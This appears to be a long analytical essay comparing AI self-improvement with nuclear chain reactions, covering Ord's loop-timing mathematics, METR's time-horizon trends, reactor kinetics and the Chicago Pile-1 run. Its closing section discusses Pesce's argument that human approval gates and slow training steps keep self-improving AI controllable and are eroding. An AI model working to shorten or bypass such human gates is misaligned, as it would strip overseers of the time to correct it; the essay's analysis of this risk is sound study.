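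Part of the quarrel was about what to measure. Yudkowsky asked what the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress would be. Christiano proposed the amount of computing needed for a fixed task, which falls as methods improve. Yudkowsky replied that this would be nice to know but had no obvious bearing on anything important. Christiano's measure is essentially the quantity A. Those who estimate r also use this measure, so their results are only as relevant as it is. Astral Codex Ten illustrates Yudkowsky's worry with an imaginary AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed. The growth is steady and no feedback loop crosses a threshold, but what the AI can do to the world changes abruptly. An r estimated from efficiency data could not reveal that change.

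Christiano also expected the intermediate stage to last because companies would be spending enormous sums on anything that made AI more useful. If a crude form of self-improvement was even slightly profitable, someone would sell it before the refined form existed. Events since then fit this part of his forecast. By March 2025 several AI researchers had told Eth and Davidson that an autocomplete program for code roughly doubled their programming productivity, and in August 2026 Ord still described the automation of AI research as partial. The intermediate stage has therefore already lasted far more than an hour. We can't infer from this how long the rest of the approach to the threshold will take, and AI that is useful for research is not necessarily close to the threshold, because that again depends on r.

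Christiano allowed for one case in which his argument would fail. He thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people were unable or unwilling to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what the AI could do, and then one day started to. Models would have kept improving in the meantime without contributing to that research. This would be like Fermi's team leaving the control rod in while stacking uranium for years, then pulling it out all at once.

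## The speed: time per generation and doubling time

The speed of a chain reaction depends as much on the generation time, T, as on k, and T depends on what a neutron does between one fission and the next.

### From nanoseconds to decades

In the metal core of a bomb, a neutron flies more or less straight to its next collision. *Time of Reaction*, a page on Atomic Archive, gives its speed as about 10 million metres per second, or 3 percent of the speed of light. A critical mass of uranium is about a tenth of a metre across, so a neutron crosses it in about ten nanoseconds. Physicists at Los Alamos, where the United States built its first atomic bombs, called this time a "shake", after the shake of a lamb's tail. The explosion lasts about 80 shakes, just under a microsecond. If every fission caused two more, 80 doublings would turn one fission into about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in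 half a kilogram of uranium.

*Generation Time*, a page from a US Department of Energy handbook, divides a neutron generation in most reactors into three parts. The neutron first slows down by colliding with other atoms, which takes between a millionth and a ten-thousandth of a second. It then moves around until a fuel nucleus absorbs it, and finally the nucleus emits new neutrons. *Criticality and time constants* (Craig, 2006) puts the second part at about a thousandth of a second, which makes a generation about 100,000 times as long as in bomb metal. Generations are much shorter in some reactors. A training text from the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, mentions neutron lifetimes as short as a ten-millionth of a second, which would allow ten million generations per second.

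Even a generation time of a thousandth of a second is very short for a human operator. Craig calculates that at a k of 1.01, the number of neutrons would grow 22,000-fold in one second. Real reactors respond more slowly because a small share of their neutrons are released late.

The loops through which AI could improve itself vary in duration even more than neutron generations do. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a range from seconds to decades. An AI agent might take seconds to redesign its scaffold, the software that gives a model instructions and tools. It takes months to design a better method of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. It takes decades to design a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light.

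The table shows how long each loop would take to double its output if each round increased that output by 10 percent. The times for the AI loops are round numbers within Ord's ranges.

| Loop | Time per round | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrons in bomb metal | 10 nanoseconds | 73 nanoseconds |
| Neutrons in a reactor | 1 millisecond | 7.3 milliseconds |
| AI redesigning its scaffold | 10 seconds | 73 seconds |
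| AI improving pretraining | 4 months | 2.4 years |
| AI designing chip-printing machines | 20 years | 145 years |

Ord doubts that the shortest AI loops could run away by themselves. A scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so an agent that keeps redesigning its scaffold around an unchanged model would probably soon run out of improvements. The slower loops would then determine how fast the agent improves. Suppose a new model arrives every four months, and within a day the agent gets 30 percent more out of it by improving the scaffold. Three such gains a year multiply the agent's ability by about 2.2. Redesigning the scaffold ten times faster would barely change that, but halving the time between models would raise the figure to about 4.8.

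In bomb metal, the neutrons' generation time sets the speed of the whole reaction until the metal flies apart, because the neutrons don't depend on a slower process in this way.

### Progress in steps

The growth equation for AI software treats progress as continuous, as if each small improvement sped up research as soon as someone thought of it. Ord points out that feedback arrives in steps, as it does when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Listeners often don't notice such short steps, and a continuous equation describes them well enough. It is less clear that such an equation suits steps that last months or years.

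Ord therefore follows the AI from one loop to the next. If A is its ability, the gain per loop is A at the end of the loop divided by A at the start. The doubling time is

D = T / log₂(gain per loop)

This is the neutron formula with the gain in place of k. A loop that doubles A in one second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it in two seconds.

He also distinguishes super-exponential growth, which eventually overtakes every exponential, from singular growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. In the standard equation, any r above 1 produces both, but when progress comes in steps, growth can be super-exponential without ever becoming singular.

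### Solomonoff's four years

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of AI, gave an early example of singular growth. He assumed that the cost of computing would halve every four years with a fixed number of computer scientists, and every two years with twice as many. He then imagined spending a fixed sum every year on artificial computer scientists. Their work would make computing cheaper, so the same sum would buy more of them each year.

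In Solomonoff's equations, the size of the community becomes infinite after 4.62, 11.11 or 21.51 years, depending on the budget. The shortest time assumes that a year's spending at the initial price buys machines equal to the whole human community, and the longest assumes that it buys a hundredth of that. Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 therefore makes the time less than five times as long. Solomonoff called infinity "a bit high" and took it as a sign that the equations would break down. In the middle case, which he estimated from costs would begin around 2025, he still thought the community was very likely to grow at least a hundredfold within 11 years.

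*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* contains a simpler version, in which AI does all the work of making computers faster and the AI researchers run on those computers. Each time computing speed doubles, the researchers work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third half a year, and so on. These times add up to four years, by which point there have been infinitely many doublings.

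Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because somebody has to make the new chips and install them.

| Doubling | Time it takes, no minimum | Complete after | Time it takes, three-month minimum | Complete after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| 2nd | 12 months | 36 months | 12 months | 36 months |
| 3rd | 6 months | 42 months | 6 months | 42 months |
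| 4th | 3 months | 45 months | 3 months | 45 months |
| 5th | 6.5 weeks | 46.5 months | 3 months | 48 months |
| 10th | 1.4 days | 47.95 months | 3 months | 63 months |
| 20th | 2 minutes | just under 48 months | 3 months | 93 months |

The two versions are identical for almost four years. At 48 months, computer speed becomes infinite in the version without a minimum and reaches 32 times its starting value in the other. The minimum removes the infinity, but speed still doubles every three months, which is a 16-fold increase every year. After ten years, computers would be more than 500 million times as fast, compared with 32 times if they had kept doubling every two years. With a minimum of one year, speed would eventually double only once a year, so in practice the length of the shortest possible loop matters more than the fact that there is one.

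### When growth can reach infinity

Ord proves a general result about such sequences, which he calls the Singularity Theorem. Growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times of all the loops add up to a finite total.
- The gains in A add up without limit.

He names the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve completing infinitely many steps in a finite time. Each loop adds a finite amount to A, so A can pass every finite level before a given date only if infinitely many loops finish before that date. The gains from those loops must also add up to infinity, or A will stay below some ceiling.

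A fixed minimum generation time violates the first condition. If every loop takes at least three months, at most 40 loops fit into ten years, and 40 finite gains add up to a finite amount, however large each one is. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He expects them to have a minimum even in a case that Eth and Davidson considered, where each AI system makes the next one a little faster to train.

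The doubling time can't replace the generation time here. A loop might always take two years but bring larger gains each round, so that the first round doubles A, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 16 and the fourth by 256. The doubling times would then be two years, one year, half a year and a quarter of a year, exactly as in the simple version of Solomonoff's example. But only two rounds would be complete after four years, and A would have grown eightfold. It would grow extremely fast later, but it would never reach infinity.

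Meeting one condition easily does not make up for failing the other. Suppose the nth loop takes 1/n years (one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on) and multiplies A by 2 to the power A. The total time grows slowly but without limit, so there is no singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* contrasts this with a process whose nth loop takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to A. Those times add up to about 100 years, and by then A is infinite.

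Suppose both processes start with A at 1. In the first, A is 2 after one loop, 8 after two and 2,048 after three, and after four loops, which take just over two years, it has 620 digits. The second process takes about 13 years to complete a million loops, which add roughly 14 to A. The first process would be far more dangerous, although only the second is singular. Whether growth is singular is a poor guide to danger because it depends on what happens after infinitely many loops, which no real process will ever complete. The concept is still useful because it shows that T has to shrink for growth to be singular, and so draws attention to how far T can fall.

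The theorem also changes how to read an accelerating trend. Suppose a measure of AI ability, A, grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. Ord notes that if the pattern continued, A would follow e to the power 0.05t², with t in months, which is finite at every date. A would still rise more than a thousandfold in the first year. An economist using the standard equation might take the same three months of growth for the approach to a singularity.

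Continuous models can also produce growth that is super-exponential but doesn't reach infinity in finite time, for example if A grows at a rate proportional to A × log A. According to Ord, the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred an equation of this form because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Such growth is a narrow special case among continuous models, but it is the normal form of super-exponential growth when there is a minimum generation time.

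### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks that if there is a shortest possible loop, an intelligence explosion might pass through four phases. At first people do all the research, and A grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls from human towards machine timescales, and growth is super-exponential for as long as it keeps falling. Once research is fully automated and the loop can get no shorter, A grows exponentially again, but much faster. Finally, A levels off near a ceiling. Ord assumes here that each loop improves A by the same percentage, so the acceleration in the second phase comes entirely from shorter loops.

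The second phase could mislead forecasters. Suppose each loop raises A by 20 percent, the first loop takes a year, and each later loop takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If this continued forever, A would reach infinity after exactly ten years. But suppose no loop can take less than a month. The loops reach that limit after about nine years and two months, by which time A has grown 80-fold. The roughly ten months left before the ten-year mark allow only nine more loops, which raise A about fivefold. A forecaster who had fitted the earlier data perfectly would have been right for nine years, then wrongly predicted that A would reach infinity at the end of the tenth.

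The doubling time in this example falls from 46 months to less than four, which would still be very fast. Past speed is a worse guide to future speed in AI than in a reactor, because AI could speed up its own development, whereas neutrons do not get faster as a reaction proceeds.

Ord warns that AI could become dangerous even if r never rises above 1. If automation made research ten times as fast and then had no further effect, the shape of the curve would not change, but each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the old pace. Work on making AI safe might not speed up as much as work on making it powerful, and society would have less time to learn from the problems of each generation of models before the next arrived. A competitor three months behind the leader would be as far behind as one that trails by two and a half years today. A government that needed two years to pass a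 law would face 20 years' worth of progress in the meantime.

### The doubling time of AI's time horizon

METR publishes the best-known doubling time in AI, which is for models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes with 50% success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon of any public model was about an hour in March 2025, and is now up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

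Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR produced its earlier figures. METR collected 228 tasks, mostly in software, such as writing a function or training a program to sort data into categories. A scoring program judges each result. METR timed software engineers on the tasks, typically with four attempts at each, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29 percent of the tasks it had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate. It then had each model try the tasks repeatedly and worked out the task length, measured by how long humans take rather than how long the model takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. For GPT-4, a model from 2023, that length was four minutes.

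The trend has become steeper. In January METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019. For models released since 2023, it found a doubling time of 165 days with its old set of tasks and 131 days with a newer set. The latest figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Time horizons are therefore now growing about tenfold a year, compared with an average of less than fourfold a year since 2019. Some of the apparent acceleration comes from changes in the tasks, since the old and new sets give different doubling times for the same period.

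The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the test had too few long tasks. A blogger, ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for errors in the human completion times. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation, because an error that doubles every horizon leaves the time between doublings unchanged. One possible bias, still untested, could change the doubling time. If METR's more skilled engineers worked on the harder tasks, their times would make long tasks look shorter than they are.

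It is harder to say how much more capable AI becomes with each doubling. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend also describes a particular kind of work. Epoch AI found AI progress accelerating on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train models by trial and error. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, which requires more judgement, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

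Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the trend badly misrepresents ordinary research work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. At a success rate of 80 percent, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not affect the doubling time, but he also finds that from June to October OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated ones. Four months is a short period, and he is criticising estimates derived from other benchmarks, not METR's own measurements. But self-improvement depends on the work inside AI companies, so AI's usefulness for research probably takes longer than 3.6 months to double.

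### Why fast growth need not be a chain reaction

Even an undisputed doubling time of 3.6 months wouldn't show that AI progress sustains itself. A subcritical pile with a k of 0.5 settles at twice the strength of its neutron source. If an experimenter doubles the source every 3.6 months, the pile's activity doubles at the same rate, even though the reaction would die out without the source. AI companies have likewise been increasing their inputs for years by hiring staff and buying chips. If those inputs doubled every six months and each doubling multiplied the time horizon by 3.2, the horizon would double every 3.6 months with no help from AI.

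A physicist can remove the neutron source and see whether the reaction continues. Nobody has done the equivalent in AI, which would mean holding chips and staff constant for a year or two. Acceleration is somewhat better evidence of feedback from AI to research than speed is, since such feedback would tend to shorten the doubling time. Other things could also shorten it, such as a faster rise in spending or a new training method that makes progress easier for a while.

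There is direct evidence of some feedback. For example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that AI may have doubled the pace of progress there. In response, Tom Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that he now expects AI to automate AI research considerably sooner than he had thought. He is only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate with the stock of chips held fixed, partly because a shortage of chips for experiments could still slow it later. He also attributes some of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, which made progress easier for both human and AI researchers.

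One also cannot infer the generation time from the doubling time alone. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months could come from a loop that takes one month and gains 21 percent per round, or from one that takes four months and gains 116 percent. Attempts to slow the two loops would have different effects. If a company paused for six weeks to check its latest model, it would miss at least one whole round of the first loop but less than half a round of the second. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

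### A time horizon could become infinite

Physicists measure the doubling time of a pile by counting fissions, but AI ability has no agreed unit. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a player of fixed strength. The choice of scale can therefore determine whether growth is super-exponential. It often doesn't affect whether growth is singular, meaning that it reaches infinity in a finite time, because if a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm.

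Time horizons are an exception, because they can become infinite while other measures of the same ability remain finite. Suppose a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of human work. If that chance is 50 percent, its time horizon is one hour. A chance of 2.5 percent gives about 27 hours, and a chance of 0.1 percent gives 693 hours. If the model never made a fatal mistake, its horizon would be infinite, even though its hourly reliability would be only 2.5 percentage points higher than in the 27-hour case.

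Ord compares the time horizon with the mean time between failures, a measure engineers use for machines. A model with an infinite horizon would perform the kind of task in the test perfectly, at any length. It could still be bad at learning from experience or having original ideas, and another model might solve much harder problems with far less computing. An infinite horizon would also do little by itself to bring about singular growth, because the horizon measures how long a model can work without failing, while singular growth requires loops that take less and less time.

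## Delayed neutrons and the narrow margin that makes a reactor controllable

If every neutron in a reactor appeared at the moment of fission, nobody could run one by hand. With a generation time of a thousandth of a second and a k of 1.0006, the reaction would double every 1.2 seconds, or 52 times in a minute. Real reactors are slow enough to control because about one neutron in 150 is released after a delay.

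### Where the late neutrons come from

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases more than 99 percent of the new neutrons almost instantly, and these are called prompt neutrons. The rest, called delayed neutrons, come later from the fragments of the split nucleus. One such fragment, bromine-87, has a half-life of about 55 seconds and decays into krypton, which sometimes has enough energy left to emit a neutron. Other fragments do the same after a fraction of a second or several seconds, and the average delay is about 12.5 seconds. The delayed fraction, β, is about 0.65 percent for uranium-235 and only about 0.2 percent for plutonium-239.

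Delayed neutrons can set the pace of the whole reaction despite their small share because k counts all the neutrons, prompt and delayed. In a pile with a k of 1.0006, each fission causes an average of 1.0006 further fissions, but prompt neutrons cause only 0.9941 of them. The pile is therefore subcritical on prompt neutrons alone. A chain of prompt fissions that starts from a single fission dies out, usually within a second, after about 169 fissions on average.

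Those 169 fissions leave unstable fragments. Over the following seconds and minutes, the fragments release enough delayed neutrons to cause about 1.1 new fissions, each of which starts another short chain of prompt fissions. This slow loop therefore grows by 10 percent per round, and each round takes about 12.5 seconds. The formula gives a doubling time of about 90 seconds for these values. The true figure is slightly lower because some delays are much shorter than the average.

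As k rises, the prompt chains get longer. When k is 1.005, they average about 650 fissions, and each round of the slow loop multiplies the reaction by more than four. At about 1.0065, the prompt chains no longer die out, so the delayed neutrons no longer limit how fast the reaction grows. Physicists call a reactor in this state prompt critical.

### Two equations for a reactor

Let n be the number of neutrons in the reactor and W the number of fragments waiting to release one. The simplest model of how they change is

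dn/dt = ((ρ − β) / T) × n + λ × W

dW/dt = (β / T) × n − λ × W

The reactivity ρ is (k − 1)/k, which is nearly k − 1 when k is close to 1. T is the generation time of the prompt neutrons. λ is the chance per second that a waiting fragment releases its neutron, about 0.08. In the first equation, n would shrink with prompt neutrons alone as long as ρ is below β, but the waiting fragments add more neutrons. In the second, fissions add fragments to the store and decay removes them. The model treats all the fragments as one average kind, but engineers usually distinguish six.

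If ρ is well below β, the neutrons adjust to the store of fragments within a fraction of a second, so the two terms in the first equation almost cancel. That gives n = λ × T × W / (β − ρ). Substituting this into the second equation shows that W, and n along with it, grows exponentially. The time it takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.72, is

(β − ρ) / (λ × ρ)

Below prompt critical, the growth rate depends on how long the fission fragments take to decay, so it hardly matters to the operator whether the prompt generation time T is a thousandth of a second or a millionth.

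For a k of 1.0006, the formula gives 123 seconds, which is a doubling time of about 85 seconds. The table compares rounded doubling times from the full pair of equations with those of an imaginary reactor in which every neutron is prompt. The generation time is one millisecond in both cases.

| k | Doubling time, all neutrons prompt | Doubling time, 0.65% delayed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0006 | 1.2 seconds | 85 seconds |
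| 1.003 | 0.23 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 1.005 | 0.14 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 1.0065 | 0.11 seconds | 1 second |
| 1.01 | 0.07 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 1.02 | 0.035 seconds | 0.05 seconds |

The doubling time falls steeply but continuously around a k of 1.0065, the upper end of the control margin, from 11 seconds at 1.003 to a fifth of a second at 1.01. At 1.02, the delayed neutrons hardly slow the reaction, and it grows about 500,000-fold in one second. Operators stay near the bottom of the control margin.

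### Chicago Pile-1

Fermi's team built the first pile in a squash court under the stands of a university stadium. Anderson, who led the night shift, writes in *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard* that they began stacking on 16 November 1942. They planned a rough sphere of about 75 layers of graphite bricks, with lumps of uranium in alternate layers.

Every night the team left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they counted the radioactivity neutrons had induced in it. Spontaneous fission in the uranium supplied enough neutrons, so they added no other source. Fermi (1952) lists the counts in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, and the table gives about half of them.

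| Layers | Counts per minute | Effective radius squared ÷ counts |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 25 | 148 | 270 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | no steady value | – |

The count climbs towards infinity as k approaches 1, and it is hard to judge by eye where the curve will become vertical. Fermi therefore used the ratio in the last column, which falls to zero at the same point. A straight line through the values for layers 51 and 54 reaches zero just short of layer 56. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, the pile became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. The builders added one more layer and stopped.

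Anderson's crew finished the 57th layer on the night of 1 December. They took out all but one of the cadmium strips, which absorb neutrons, and saw from the neutron count that the pile would go critical without the last one. Anderson was tempted to pull it and be the first person to make a pile go critical. But Fermi had foreseen this and had made him promise to take the measurement, lock all the strips back in place and go to bed.

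The next morning, a physicist named George Weil drew out the last rod in stages on Fermi's instructions. After the pull at 10:37, Fermi pointed to a spot on the chart and said the trace would climb to it and level off, which it did a few minutes later. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) gives a detailed account of the day based on interviews with more than a dozen of those present. One of them, Albert Wattenberg, later recalled that the neutron level settled each time at the value Fermi had predicted, according to Schwartz's (2017) biography of Fermi. At 11:35 a safety rod crashed into the pile because someone had set its automatic trigger too low, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch. Before the final one-foot pull that afternoon, he told Arthur Compton, the head of the laboratory, that this time the trace would not level off. After several minutes with his slide rule,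 he announced that the curve was exponential.

With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006, and Fermi gives the "relaxation time" as about two minutes. That agrees with the 123 seconds from the two equations, but he may well have calculated k from the speed of the rise, in which case the agreement isn't an independent test. Nearer to critical, the pile was slower still. With one of the rods a centimetre out from the critical position, the relaxation time was about four hours, which means a centimetre of rod changed k by only about six millionths. To hold the power steady, an operator moved the rod a centimetre or two in or out every so often, mainly to make up for changes in air pressure. The team had built an automatic regulator to do this, but seldom used it because people found the work so easy.

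### How long the pile ran

Accounts disagree about what happened after the last pull of the control rod. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* says the reaction doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000-fold. Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015) says the pile ran critical for 4.5 minutes at about half a watt.

The 28 minutes come from the timetable in the U.S. Department of Energy account, where Weil makes the last pull at 3:25 and Fermi orders the shutdown at 3:53. Later writers interpret the figure differently. Schwartz treats it as the time the pile spent critical, while Argonne National Laboratory treats it as the time the team needed to achieve a self-sustaining reaction. The timetable is also uncertain. A footnote to the same account, citing Anderson, moves the official time from 3:25 to 3:36, which would shorten the interval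 to 17 minutes.

The last pull can have raised the power at most about 175-fold. Smyth puts the highest power that day at about half a watt, or about 2.2 million counts per minute by the formula Fermi used to convert foil counts to power. The count had already reached 12,400 at 54 layers. The finished pile was closer to critical than that before the last pull, because a foot of rod changed k by only about 0.0002, while each of the last layers changed it by about 0.0006. A 16,000-fold rise would have had to start from about 135 counts per minute, the level of a pile only 24 layers high.

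At a k of 1.0006, a 175-fold rise takes less than 11 minutes. In 28 minutes, power would have risen more than 800,000-fold. Anderson's account also suggests a short run. He recalled that Fermi announced that the pile was critical, waited another minute, then another, and gave the order to stop when the suspense seemed too much to bear. Crawford Greenewalt, a witness from the chemical company DuPont, wrote in notes published by the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the rod was already within three inches of the critical point when he arrived that afternoon. If so, the pile was much more active before the last pull than it had been at 54 layers, so it needed even less time to reach half a watt.

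The shorter figure is therefore more credible for a pile with a k of 1.0006. In 4.5 minutes the power would have risen about ninefold. The time between the last pull and the shutdown could still have been 28 minutes if Weil left part of the rod in. The pile would then have doubled no more than about once every four minutes, with a k of about 1.0002. Either way, the 16,000-fold rise did not happen. The mistake may have come from reading the two-minute relaxation time as a doubling time. Smyth defines relaxation time as the doubling time, but Fermi separately gives the doubling time as roughly a minute.

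The sources also differ on who or what ended the run. Most participants remembered Fermi calling for the emergency rod, but he wrote in his report that an automatic safety device pulled the rods in when the power reached its limit.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from Chicago

Yudkowsky and Soares don't need the 16,000-fold figure for their argument, which is that a pile's useful range lies directly below its lethal one. A pile produces only a little heat until k reaches 1, so anyone who wants power from it has to go that far. By their account, it explodes if k then rises another 0.65 percent. Engineers therefore cannot approach the useful range without also approaching the lethal one. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "a kind of problem that reality is allowed to hand you", and they fear that AI will be another case.

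They credit the safety of the Chicago pile to understanding rather than procedure. The pile had no containment building and stood in the middle of a large city. James Conant, who chaired the committee that oversaw wartime research, is said to have turned white when he found out. By the standards of today's safety culture, the experiment should have ended badly. But Fermi had worked out the physics beforehand, including the difference between prompt and delayed neutrons, so he knew where to stop. They think people are very far from understanding AI even a fraction as well.

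The first part of the argument conflates k with power. A reactor at a steady half watt and one at a steady billion watts both have a k of exactly 1. Operators increase power by raising k slightly above 1, then bring it back. Ten days after the first run, Fermi's team took the pile to 200 watts, 400 times the earlier peak, without going any nearer to prompt critical. They stopped there only because of the radiation outside the building. More power therefore doesn't require a thinner margin. However, the design of power reactors gives Yudkowsky and Soares some support. These reactors use up their fuel, so designers put in far more than is needed at first and hold k down with absorbers. If enough of the absorbers came out at once, k could rise well past 1.0065.

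The pile was also further from prompt criticality than the supplement implies. With all the cadmium out, k was only 1.0006, which used up less than a tenth of the margin, so nobody could have made the pile prompt critical by withdrawing rods. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Fermi with not ordering the rod out further at that point, but there was no more to withdraw. Each centimetre of rod withdrawn raised k by six millionths, so using up the whole margin would have taken about 11 metres of rod, in a pile less than eight metres across.

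The decision that mattered came earlier, when the team stopped at layer 57. A rough calculation from the dimensions and average reproduction factor in Fermi's report suggests that the full sphere would have had a k of about 1.008 with the cadmium out, which is past prompt critical. This assumes the upper layers were as good as the rest. A crew that followed the original plan and then pulled out every strip could have had a disaster. This is better evidence than Fermi's restraint with the rod for the claim that somebody had to understand the process.

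Theory alone would not have been enough. Before building the pile, the team had measured the reproduction factor of each uranium and graphite arrangement in smaller test piles. When Fermi compared these values with the finished pile, he concluded that they were probably too low by 0.003 or 0.004, about half the control margin. The team made up for the error by counting neutrons as the pile grew, following a strict routine. Cadmium strips stayed in the pile while people worked on it and came out only once a day for the count. Only two people had keys to the padlocks, and on the last night Anderson went no further because he had promised not to.

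So the contrast between understanding and procedure is overstated. Fermi's team followed many procedures, which physicists had designed because they knew what could go wrong. An inspector who didn't know about k would have had no reason to care about the foil counts. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that rules would have been nearly worthless in Chicago without such knowledge, but that doesn't mean the physicists would have been safe without the rules.

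Fermi discovered how to use the delayed neutrons, but he was also lucky that uranium produces them. If uranium had released all its neutrons promptly, the reaction would have doubled about every second at k = 1.0006, however well he understood the pile. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that he might have been wrong about the pile. They imagine an unknown effect that appears only at higher power and pushes k from 1.0006 to 1.02 before anyone can react. As a real case of such ignorance, they cite the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test. Its designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel was inert, but it reacted, and the bomb was about three times as powerful as they expected.

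### Past prompt critical

No one could have controlled the imagined jump in k to 1.02, because the pile's safety rods took about two seconds to go in. In that time, the reaction grows by less than 2 percent at a k of 1.0006, but at 1.02 it would grow more than 200-billion-fold if nothing else intervened.

What happens next depends on the reactor, because k changes as the fuel heats up. In some designs it falls fast enough to end the surge before anything breaks. In others the fuel melts, or water flashes into steam and bursts the reactor apart. "Explodes" is accurate for only some of these outcomes. In the supplement's own scenario of a runaway pile in Chicago, graphite burns and uranium melts into slag, leaving an exclusion zone around the site.

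None of these is a nuclear detonation like a bomb's. A bomb gets through its 80 or so generations before the metal flies apart. The Chicago pile was far too slow for that, because it could sustain a reaction only with neutrons that had been slowed by graphite. Even at a k of 1.02, 80 doublings would take more than four seconds, and the fuel would melt or scatter long before then.

Heating the pile's 40 or so tonnes of uranium and uranium oxide to the oxide's melting point takes very roughly 40 billion joules. That is the energy of about ten tonnes of TNT, compared with about 15,000 tonnes for the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. Compton made the same distinction before he let the experiment go ahead. In a passage that Anderson quotes, he wrote that he and his colleagues did not see how "a true nuclear explosion" could occur. He worried instead about how much radioactive material an accident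 could release in the middle of a city.

A pile can also destroy itself without becoming prompt critical. If Fermi's team had left their pile alone at half a watt, and k had stayed at 1.0006, the power would have reached 100 million watts in about 40 minutes. The delayed neutrons would not have prevented this, but they would have given someone most of that time to push a rod back in.

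## Slow steps in AI development as a counterpart to delayed neutrons

Some steps in making a better AI model take seconds and others take years. The slow ones, such as training runs, human review and building chip factories, might limit AI progress the way delayed neutrons limit a reactor. Fewer than one neutron in a hundred is delayed, but those few slow the chain reaction enough for people to control it. Pesce (2026) argues in *Delayed Neutrons* that such delays are the only reason people can still govern AI that improves itself, and that the delays are shrinking.

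### Pesce's delays and his remedy

Mark Pesce, of the University of Sydney, thinks a feedback loop already exists in which AI models write mathematical proofs, a small program checks them, and models trained on the checked, error-free proofs write better ones. He doesn't share the comfort some people take in calling such a process compound interest rather than an explosion, because growth of 7 percent a round is gentle if a round takes a year but explosive if it takes a minute.

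He then lists the delays that keep the loop at its present pace. Each new generation of models takes months to train. A chip factory takes three to four years to build, and its power supply takes longer. There are also human "gates", where a person approves the system's specification, any loosening of its tests, and any widening of the limits within which it works. Pesce thinks that, for now, these delays together keep the loop slow enough for institutions to act.

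Pesce gives two reasons for thinking that the delays are eroding. Researchers are building systems that improve while in use, which removes the wait for the next training run. Companies are also under pressure to drop human sign-offs, because each one takes time and rivals without them move faster. Both reasons are plausible, but Pesce measures neither effect, and he cites an earlier essay of his own for the length of the physical delays. He is also inconsistent about how firm those delays are, writing first that no cleverness inside the loop can shorten them and later that every delay on his list is contingent.

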